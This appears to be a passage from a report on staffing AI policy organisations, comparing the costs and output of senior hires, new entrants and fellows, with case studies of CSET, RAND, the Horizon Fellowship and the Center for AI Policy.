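A more senior House aide may be less useful at first because of the one-year ban on lobbying former employers. In 2026 it applied to staff of House members and committees who earned at least $130,500, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026). The ban therefore covers the typical chief of staff but not the typical legislative director. A nonprofit that needs to lobby the House this spring may do better with the legislative director, who is also likely to cost less.

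An organisation that tries to recruit an aide can also lose that aide's help with legislation. House staff paid above the threshold must tell the committee within three business days of starting to negotiate a job with a private employer. They must then withdraw from any matter in which that employer creates a real or apparent conflict of interest. An advocacy group that offers a job to the aide handling its bill could therefore take that aide off the bill just before a vote.

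Former White House officials may not lobby the White House for a year, but they may lobby Congress and other agencies straight away, according to The Independent's *Staffers are already fleeing the Trump administration for cushy lobbying jobs*. A former aide could therefore start work on a Senate bill at once, but not on an order that White House staff are drafting.

### What the prices do to the worked example

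The worked example assumed that one senior hire costs as much as three new entrants. Daybook's *Public Affairs Careers* (2026), which draws on 1,061 postings, reports a median advertised salary of $62,500 for entry-level jobs. The middle of GovAI's salary range is $187,500, so the assumption is about right there. The middle of the AI Policy Network's range is $300,000, which would cover almost five new entrants. At the odds used earlier, even four would average 11.1 units, more than the senior hire's 10.35.

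But new entrants' pay rises as they gain experience. The median posting offers $100,000 at mid-level and $153,000 at senior level. A new entrant who earned $62,500 for two years, $100,000 for the next six and $153,000 for the last two would cost about $1.03 million over ten years, against $1.88 million for the senior hire at GovAI's price. The same budget would then employ fewer than two new entrants over the decade instead of three.

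A fellowship avoids most of that expense because another employer takes over the salary. Suppose a donor pays three fellows an entry-level salary for two years, sends them to jobs in government or elsewhere, and starts again with three more. Assume they all keep working on AI policy and improve at the rate assumed earlier. Each fellow costs $125,000 in pay. The table compares the three options at GovAI's price, in units of useful work.

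| Window closes after | One senior hire | New entrants who stay on staff | Fellows who move on after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 years | 10.5 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 years | 28.5 | 20 | 70.2 |
| Average at odds of 50%, 30% and 20% | 10.35 | 5.4 | 16.1 |

If the organisation keeps its new entrants, their pay rises remove their advantage even over ten years. They are then worth about as much on average as a half-committed senior, who produces 5.2 units. Fellows do much better, but almost entirely because the window is ten years long.

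The fellows' figure is too high because it leaves out supervision and assumes that nobody leaves the field. Half a day a week from a supervisor on $187,500 adds $18,750 a year to the cost of each fellow and reduces the fellows' average to 12.4 units. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS's report that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, and Zurek doubts that fellowships as a whole do much better. If a fifth of the fellows contributed nothing, their average would fall to 9.9, slightly below the senior's.

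A senior hire who costs $300,000 is harder to justify on these odds. The same money would pay for 60% more fellows, who would average nearly 16 units after both deductions. But if the window closes within four years, the senior hire still produces more than the fellows. An employer confident that it will close that early should pay the $300,000, provided the candidate is committed. Anyone who gives a ten-year window a one-in-five chance has good reason to fund fellowships too, as long as there are enough offices with jobs for the fellows and staff with time to teach them.

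## CSET and RAND: senior leaders with junior analysts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started with senior people and trained junior staff under them. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He later took a similar approach at RAND, a much older and larger research organisation with close ties to the federal government. Staff from both worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, so their record shows what mixing senior and junior staff can achieve and how long the results last.

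### A founder with standing and commitment

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET. The grant created the country's largest centre for AI and policy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

Open Philanthropy explained its choice in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It had privately asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, and concluded that they respected him and found him credible. It also believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and combined this outlook with government experience "to a unique degree". It would have to reconsider its support if he left.

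Matheny therefore closely matched the fully committed senior hire in the worked example, and he also had skill, contacts and formal standing. But the funder thought he was the only such person, which supports the objection that people like him are too scarce to build a general strategy on.

Several of his first colleagues were also veterans. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, and James Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces. Others were earlier in their careers. Helen Toner had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had published his first book, on cybersecurity, two years before.

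Short timelines played little part in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund CSET. It wanted policymakers to have good advice over the long run, and it worried that the grant might be premature. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and recommended another $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. Matheny had left for the White House by then, so Open Philanthropy had reconsidered its support before giving more. CSET had grown to over 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports in about two and a half years. Dewey Murdick, another former IARPA official from the founding team, had taken over as director. CSET survived the loss of its founder, perhaps because he had hired other experienced people who could replace him.

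### Who does what

Recent job notices describe how both organisations intend to divide the work, though the division may differ in practice. In CSET's September 2026 notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, the lead chooses the research area's priorities, briefs policymakers, talks to funders and the press, and manages research fellows, analysts and student assistants. A separate data science team helps design studies and builds the datasets.

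At RAND, a junior researcher might build quantitative models, forecast AI capabilities, work out policy options on export controls and chips, or track data centres. *AI Policy Research Residents* join teams of technical and policy experts for one year, renewable up to three. An earlier fellowship, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, was open to anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and typically lasted six months. RAND evidently expects residents and fellows to produce something useful within months, much sooner than the new entrants in the worked example do.

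The senior staff choose the questions and provide access and credibility, while the junior staff work with data, write first drafts and supply some of the technical knowledge. For example, an analyst who can estimate how many advanced chips a country will have next year may depend on a former official, who could not make the estimate, to know which officials need it and how soon.

Senior staff also bring technical knowledge. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's AI centre, came from Google, where his team used machine learning to forecast floods. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he describes the centre's role as bringing together technologists, national security officials and policymakers.

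Few of CSET's analysts appear to be beginners. CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 in-house staff in July 2026, including three senior fellows, seven research fellows and 13 analysts. Most of the others were directors, data scientists, engineers, and communications or operations staff. Nine of the 13 analysts had "senior" in their titles, though titles are a poor guide to experience, and a senior analyst may still have well under the ten years that would make someone a senior hire. But CSET had 1.3 analysts for each fellow, which looks quite different from an organisation in which one senior person trains many graduates.

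### How many juniors one senior can supervise

The employers MATS interviewed thought that a senior researcher could mentor only a few people well. The earlier cost estimate assumed that each researcher needs half a day of supervision a week. At that rate, a senior person who spent half of every week on supervision could look after five. RAND advertised for a senior lead to run two AI security teams with more than 15 researchers between them. Supervising 15 researchers at the same rate would take seven and a half days a week, so the lead would have to rely on other people to do most of the teaching.

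In the worked example, a senior who spends half a day a week supervising one junior loses 0.3 units of their own work a year, which is more than a new entrant produces at first. New entrants take about two years and four months to make up for the work lost to supervising them, and if the window closes before then, the senior would have achieved more alone.

However, an analyst who arrives with a skill the senior lacks, such as cleaning datasets or testing models, and produces 0.6 units a year from the start, adds twice as much output as the senior loses by supervising them. This favours the kind of junior staff that CSET and RAND seem to look for, who already have technical or research skills and mainly lack government experience.

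RAND is also developing "AI analysts" to do its AI centre's research at machine speed and scale, which could reduce the number of junior posts there.

### From CSET to the White House

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, about two years after founding CSET, and stayed until June 2022. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) supplied for a congressional hearing, he was in charge of technology and security policy there and held posts at the White House science office and the National Security Council.

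Matheny brought Buchanan in from CSET and asked him to help craft AI policy, according to documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

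Buchanan already had a book and a teaching post, so he was not entirely a new entrant, but he was far less senior than Matheny. He reached the White House quickly because someone he had worked for was already there. CSET reported in 2021 that other former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the science office and Congress, and that some current staff were serving as fellows in the legislative and executive branches. Some of CSET's people therefore reached government within two or three years, though CSET did not give their names, ranks or earlier experience. The timing also depended heavily on the 2020 election, which put people who wanted Matheny's advice in charge of the White House.

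The best-known policy from this period is the restriction on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Semafor called Buchanan one of its key architects. The documents show how he got his job and who paid him, but the evidence of his importance to the chip policy comes from journalists' accounts. Any claim that his years at CSET, or its research, changed the outcome is an inference. Many officials wanted to restrict China's access to advanced technology, and the administration might have adopted similar controls without him.

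Jeff Alstott's career took a similar path. He worked in the intelligence community before holding technology posts at the National Security Council and the science office, according to his conference biography, SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). He then became the founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

### RAND and the order of October 2023

Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022. A year later it had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of over $350 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. He had needed to build a reputation for CSET, but RAND already had one, so he could add AI specialists to an institution that officials used.

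Open Philanthropy again backed him personally. In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he put part of it into a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* lists a further $2.5 million for training and research, and praises his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists another $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* another $2.5 million. One senior hire's reputation thus helped to raise money for training new entrants, a benefit the worked example leaves out.

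President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, collected the evidence of RAND's involvement in a letter to Matheny, available from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024):

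- Matheny said a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House to draft the order.
- A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4.
- Cruz observed that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September.

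RAND and its critics therefore agree that RAND contributed to the order but disagree about how much. The order's match with Alstott's testimony is the weakest evidence, because the White House had announced in July that it was working on an order, and he may have recommended measures that officials already planned. Nobody outside the drafting process can tell which parts of the order would have been missing without RAND.

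The people whose roles are on record were mostly senior. Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked in the White House, so they would have known which officials were writing the order and what form of text those officials could use. Much less is on record about junior analysts, whose calculations may have supported the drafts without anyone outside RAND knowing.

### The charge that donors steered policy

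Journalists were already examining who was funding such work by the time Biden signed the order. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new AI policy groups had links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and to donors such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

In September 2024, Cruz accused RAND of playing an outsized role in an order that, he claimed, would protect established AI companies. He put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million. He objected to arrangements like Buchanan's, arguing that specialists on loan from outside organisations might serve those organisations' funders. He also criticised the Horizon Institute, which places AI fellows in government and had Matheny on its board.

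Some of his details were wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also said Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Anthropic has said Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But there was a real financial link, because Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, when his foundation was paying for almost all of CSET's work. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

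Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2021, Murdick argued that CSET's long-term funding made researchers more independent, because experts could choose the topics and did not have to deliver short projects for a sponsor.

Neither Cruz's letter nor the released documents show a donor telling anyone what to write. But a donor can also gain influence by funding an institute run by someone who already agrees with it. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it chose Matheny partly for his attention to risk. To a funder this is screening for commitment, but an opponent may see it as buying a policy. An organisation that hires well-connected people for their commitment should expect this accusation and disclose its funding before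 someone else does.

The attention also takes up staff time. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to name everyone who had worked on the order and everyone it had hired from the federal government since. He later became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and questioned another nonprofit about its support for what he called the "now-rescinded" order, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

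### What outlasted the order

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the duty to report on powerful models. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make such reports routine, but had not finished it.

NIST's guidance on managing AI risks remained available, and agencies kept the chief AI officers they had appointed. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up alongside the order, kept testing models. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

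The chip restrictions lasted longer than the order. The controls on China that began in October 2022 stayed in force after Trump took office, although his administration later allowed sales of some chips that they had blocked. The Washington Examiner reports that the administration rescinded the rule, but the Commerce Department dropped a later one in May 2025, which was issued in Biden's last week and limited exports to most of the world. Both parties supported restricting China, which probably protected the policy better than its authors' contacts could have.

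Government testing returned in a weaker form in June 2026, when Trump signed an order that lets national security agencies test the most powerful models if the developers agree. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at a think tank allied with Trump, explained and welcomed the order in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, so the idea had gained supporters well outside RAND and CSET. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained that presidents had created and then scrapped rules for frontier models several times since 2023.

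Well-connected staff may find an executive order the quickest way to get a result, but the next president can quickly revoke it. An organisation that expects the window of influence to close within 18 months might accept rules that last for 15. If it expects the window to stay open for a decade, it has more reason to use its contacts to pursue legislation or policies that both parties support.

### The people and institutes in late 2026

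Most of Biden's leading AI staff moved to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. They still know how the White House works but have lost many of the colleagues who gave them access to it. Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026. Buchanan was not on CSET's staff list that July.

Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and by July 2026 she held the post permanently. Of the seven founding colleagues Open Philanthropy named in 2019, only she and Hannas remained on the in-house staff. She took more than six years to rise from director of strategy to the top job, which is too slow for anyone who expects little time to influence AI governance. But an organisation that hired only veterans might have had nobody to promote.

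CSET is about the same size as in 2021, and much of its work bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. The research area it was hiring for in September studies how the US government and others can use AI effectively, though this includes human control of military systems. In 2019, its funder hoped to make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. The shift in emphasis is not clear evidence of mission drift, because CSET always described its subject more broadly, as technology and security. Still, a donor who cares mainly about catastrophic risk may find that experts who are free to choose their topics work on other things.

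RAND's AI work has grown faster. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged Alstott's centre with another on biosecurity and AI security to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The two centres had reached about 75 full-time staff in under three years, according to RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. Nevo leads CAST, and Alstott does not appear among the leaders in RAND's *Staff* list of November 2026.

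The centre depends less on the White House than the 2023 order did. It advises both AI companies and the government on how to build data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND credits Nevo's work on protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) with setting a security standard that many leading companies now use. The centre also works with METR to test whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen. This work relies heavily on technical skill, and companies can act on it whoever is president.

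The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 governments support, pairs senior and junior people to review the science. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. Two much younger researchers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, led the writing and the scientific work on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Several of the other writers were still doctoral students, and established scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton advised them. Bengio contributes scientific authority, which does not depend on who is president, and the younger writers can keep up with a literature that changes every month. But because the report makes no policy recommendations, its writers do not need to know which official is drafting an order or what that official would accept.

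## The Horizon Fellowship: placing new entrants in government

Ben Buchanan reached the White House quickly because his former boss at CSET already worked there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offers a similar route to people without such a connection. Remco Zwetsloot, another former CSET employee, co-founded it in 2022. Its main programme, the Horizon Fellowship, pays people who are new to policy while they work in Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank for up to two years.

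### From application to placement

Horizon wants people who know a technology, usually AI or biotechnology, and does not require policy experience. Engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors have taken part. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which set an application deadline of 30 August 2026. Candidates answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

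From January to March the new fellows train part time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but each office decides whom to accept. Most fellows get more than one offer, and they usually start work in the summer.

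Horizon recruits at three levels. The last column of the table below is the sum of salary, a $17,000 stipend for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The junior total is for a six-month term, so it includes half the salary and benefits stipend, assuming both are annual rates.

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Direct cost of first term |
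|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | up to $53,500 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | up to $153,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | $213,000 or more |

These costs exclude Horizon's staff, training and applicant selection. A fellow who stays for a second year costs about $300,000 over the two years, more than twice the earlier estimate of $125,000 for two years on an entry-level salary.

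The programme is small. In *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job notice from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, or about 20 a year. Horizon counted over 85 fellows and alumni in summer 2025 and over 100 a year later, so the 2026 cohort probably had about 15 to 20 members.

### What an office gives a newcomer

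A senior hire brings contacts to an organisation outside government, while a Horizon fellow gains them by joining a legislator's office that outsiders would be trying to reach. The fellow can talk to the legislator's other staff every day, and lobbyists and committee aides have a reason to return the fellow's calls.

Congress also has so few AI specialists that a newcomer can quickly become useful. In October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone in their own office to work only on AI, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up?* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. He said the person who handles AI in other offices also covers several other subjects. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, whose briefings the members' own aides then interpret. A fellow who has studied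 AI for three years may therefore know more about it than anyone else in the office, even if their colleagues know far more about Congress.

An agency placement can also provide formal standing, because the agency can sponsor a fellow for a security clearance if the job requires one.

However, the host directs all of a fellow's work. A fellow whose boss cares about drones will work on drones, while a senior lobbyist at an advocacy group can spend the whole week on one liability clause. Fellows also depend on their host's position. Committee staff mostly work for the majority party, so a fellow working for a committee chair may have a much weaker post if the other party wins control.

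Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks, so the youngest recruits do not get this access. Fellows who go into government normally have at least three years of relevant work or a doctorate. Although they are new to policy, they are not like the beginners in the worked example, who need two years before their output starts to rise.

### What a placement rate measures

The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds a host for nearly every fellow, and over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. When it recruited for 2026, it also gave a figure of 100%, which included alumni who had gone on to graduate study. The lower figure is more useful to a donor who wants people working on policy now.

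The near-perfect matching rate is good evidence that offices want the fellows. But a high rate is unsurprising, because Horizon chooses candidates partly for their ability to win a placement and the hosts get a full-time employee for free.

The 90% figure includes jobs at think tanks as well as in government. It doesn't show how senior the jobs are, whether they involve AI, or whether the alumni use them to reduce catastrophic risk, so someone writing speeches on farm policy would count. It also doesn't show how many fellows would have found policy jobs without Horizon, since applicants already want to work in policy.

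*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, tried to measure that difference for four other US fellowships. It used data on more than 2,000 applicants and compared fellows with similarly motivated finalists. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting it.

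If Horizon has a similar effect, three fellows in every ten are in government because of the programme. At $153,000 per fellow, that is about $510,000 for each additional person in government. The other seven may still get a better job than they would have found alone, or get it sooner, which matters if there is little time to have influence. The comparison may also understate Horizon's effect, because a machine-learning engineer probably has fewer other ways into government than a typical applicant to a public service fellowship.

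A fellow's base salary of $130,000 is above the House median for a legislative director and about $50,000 above the median for a legislative assistant, so alumni who stay in Congress may have to take a pay cut. Staying despite lower pay is some evidence of commitment to public service, though not necessarily to reducing catastrophic risk.

### How soon fellows had influence

By October 2023, within two years of Horizon's founding, its first fellows were involved in negotiations over how Congress should regulate AI, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation. The article was critical of Horizon, and critics have as much reason as supporters to make the fellows sound important. But even if the fellows only took notes, they got into those meetings much faster than most people who start at the bottom of a congressional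 office.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in late 2025, describes two fellows who went on to receive government job offers. One supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, and studied whether they could reduce the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. A fellowship lasts at most two years, so each had an offer within about two years of starting, which on the current timetable would be less than three years after applying.

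The dates are clearer in the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who entered the Senate in January 2025. While a Horizon fellow worked for him, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The fellow was close to a serious legislative attempt within months, but their contribution to it is not publicly known.

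People with technical experience can move just as fast without starting in Congress. Charles Yang left an AI start-up in 2023 for the Department of Energy, where he spent about two years. He helped set up its AI policy office and coordinated AI work across 17 national laboratories. Zwetsloot interviewed him for Horizon Launchpad's *The "AI for Science" opportunity*, which does not describe him as a former Horizon fellow.

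Some people have also moved quickly into policy jobs after Horizon's short workshops. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists where people from the previous year's three-day event were working by May 2026. Their employers included the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several think tanks. An organiser advertising its next workshop will pick the best results, and some of these people may already have been on their way to government.

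These cases suggest that the worked example is too pessimistic about the first two years, at least for people who arrive with a technical skill and go straight into an office that lacks it. They provide much less evidence about its other assumption, that a newcomer needs eight years to reach full output, because Horizon has existed for only four. No fellow has yet had time to rise to running a committee's staff by the slow route, and someone offered a job after two years still has far less authority than a chief of staff.

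With the $187,500 a year that GovAI might pay a senior hire, a donor could instead support about 1.2 Horizon fellows at a time on one-year terms. Suppose that new fellows start every year and all keep working on AI policy afterwards. At the slow rate of improvement, they would average 11.3 units of useful work across the three possible windows, slightly more than the senior hire's 10.35. If they improved twice as fast, they would average 19.5. But in a four-year window, even the faster-improving fellows would produce only 7.6 units, compared with 10.5 for the senior hire.

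That calculation credits Horizon with everything its alumni do. If only three in ten would have stayed out of government without the fellowship, and the donor counts only those three, the faster fellows' average drops from 19.5 to 5.9. A senior hire might otherwise have worked on AI elsewhere, so the donor should discount senior hires in the same way, though probably by less for someone recruited from an unrelated field.

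### The objection to donor-funded fellows

Horizon's first funding was $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which had also launched CSET. Bordelon's investigation focused on this connection and found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. It described them as part of a network that wanted policymakers to put the threat of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda. The article warned that this could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) repeated the findings four days later and called the influence covert.

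"Covert" seems too strong for a funder that publishes its grants. But a constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had no obvious way to know who paid the fellow's salary, and the fellow could be advising on laws the donor cared about.

Seven weeks after the investigation, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) interviewed Zwetsloot about the placements and Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy. The magazine described Horizon's purpose as bringing people who understand technology into public service. Horizon gave a consistent account two years later, when the Washington Examiner returned to the subject. It replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen candidates for ideology, and has fellows and donors from across the political spectrum. It also said that the host decides what each fellow works on.

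Some evidence supports this. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Offices also choose their fellows, and a senator who disliked a fellow's advice could ignore it or end the placement.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest. His objection applies even if no one gives the fellows instructions. A donor who pays for 15 AI specialists and none in, say, housing has already affected what those offices can do well. Horizon was also drawing much more from the same source by 2023, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million.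 The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy people in technology, has given millions more.

Horizon's defence is a problem for donors who mainly want to reduce catastrophic risk. If Horizon really does not select for that concern, some of their money pays for people who do not share it. But screening for it would give Horizon's critics a much better case and might lose the programme the Republican offices that now accept its fellows. An advocacy group can ask candidates what they think about extinction without causing controversy, but a programme that supplies staff to both parties has much less freedom to do so.

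Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, is more favourable to the placements. It argues that Congress and the agencies will regulate AI in any case, and that what matters is how well they do it. Government recruits slowly and pays technologists much less than companies do, so an outside organisation can help. This is a sensible reason to fund Horizon for a donor who believes that better-informed officials will usually make AI safer, though a well-informed official may also conclude that the danger is small.

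### Programmes for people who already have experience

Horizon began by recruiting newcomers but now recruits at every career stage. The senior fellow level is new for 2027. Senior fellows will lead projects and advise senior officials, and they go through the same training and matching as other fellows.

The Career Accelerator is a separate programme, part time and remote, for people who need help changing careers more than they need a placement. It offers mentoring, training and help with applications. Grants can reach $100,000, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. The people it suits include final-year undergraduates, experienced policy staff who have recently become interested in AI, and mid-career professionals who need support for three to 12 months while they change careers (La Follette School of Public Affairs, *Apply by 6/21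 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). One participant had expected the change to take years but made it in months.

These grants could help experienced applicants who cannot afford months without a salary. The Accelerator was running by early 2026, when Horizon planned two rounds for the year. Horizon also planned a second round of its newly launched AI Policy Leadership Network, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*.

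Horizon gave urgency as a reason most plainly in July 2026, when it announced the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The call, reprinted in Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), cited the rapid advance of AI and the security problems that the newest models had exposed, and said that a shortage of expert staff was holding the government back. Horizon therefore wanted people who could contribute "from day one". Candidates had less than three weeks to apply, and placements in the executive branch were to begin as soon as possible. The posts are full time and last a year (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026).

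A security clearance helps an applicant more with the fellowship than with a job at a nonprofit. Several of the possible host offices require one, and Horizon preferred candidates who had one or had held one before, because they could start sooner.

Senior fellows in the rapid programme typically have at least 10 to 15 years' experience and earn $250,000 or more, a minimum $60,000 higher than in the ordinary programme. But Horizon expected to consider most applicants for a lower track, which pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more and typically asks for two to six years of relevant work. So even when Horizon wanted people who needed no training, it did not think most of them had to be senior. An employer who required ten years' experience would miss people who have spent four years testing AI models or working on cybersecurity and may be ready for a federal office now.

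Horizon's AI for Science Fellowship, which also opened in 2026, sends people with industry experience to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Yang said the laboratories' directors had told him that a lack of skilled AI staff limited them more than a lack of computing power or money. This reason concerns a staff shortage, and the programme aims to speed up science, so the example does little to support the argument that senior people should be hired because the window for AI policy may close.

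Horizon has added these programmes, but its flagship is still the ordinary fellowship for newcomers. The fellowship's main weakness under short timelines is how long it takes to place people. The 2027 fellows will reach their offices next summer, around ten months after they applied. If Horizon keeps to the same timetable, someone who decides today to apply for the following round will start work in the summer of 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably have superhuman AI researchers before then. A donor who shares that forecast would do better to fund another rapid round, or to help fellows already in government stay there.

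## The Center for AI Policy: from volunteers to Capitol Hill veterans

Horizon supplies staff to Congress and takes no position on which laws they should help to write. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, asked congressional offices for a particular law. Volunteers started it in 2023, experienced professionals joined over the next year or so, and it ran out of money in 2025. It therefore tried both kinds of staff, though it also grew a great deal between the two periods.

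### Four volunteers and a draft law

The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director. Its first head was Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher. Larsen (2023) announced the Center that August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*.

At its launch, the Center for AI Policy wrote that many organisations were gathering influence to use later, but that it wanted to get a law passed while politicians were paying attention. In October, Larsen (2023) wrote to a federal advisory committee about what AI systems might do in the next three to ten years. The founders thus accepted that they might soon lose their chance to influence policy, and they began lobbying without waiting to recruit veterans.

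The founders' draft law would have created a federal authority to license advanced AI, monitor the hardware and shut down development in an emergency. They said it would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Readers of an autumn hiring notice from the Center for AI Policy quickly disputed this. One of the draft's tests for a "frontier" model was a score of 70% on a widely used exam for AI systems, which critics said was about the level of ChatGPT 3.5. Another test, based on the amount of training data, covered nearly every recent model that people could download freely.

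The team replied that the law needed some concrete definition and that it could raise the threshold. It was still consulting small developers at the time. A lobbyist would probably have spoken to the affected companies before making a public promise about them.

The same notice described the team as strong at developing policy but short on Washington experience, and advertised for directors of government affairs and communications. Each new employee would cost about $150,000, and the Center was already short of money. In the meantime, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, the only lobbyist on the Center's early registration was Jakub Kraus, a founder with a computer science background and no previous government post to declare.

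### The professionals arrive and the founders leave

The Center hired its first professionals that winter, but much of the original team quit soon afterwards, leaving it short-staffed again. One person who left had become less hopeful about passing significant legislation within a few years, was not excited about the team, and felt unsuited to advocacy.

Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, took over. He had handled product safety cases and advised homeless shelters on federal rules, but he had never formally led an organisation. He kept responsibility for the draft law while managing staff and recruiting more, which took about 80 hours per hire. Until October 2024 he also wrote every funding application.

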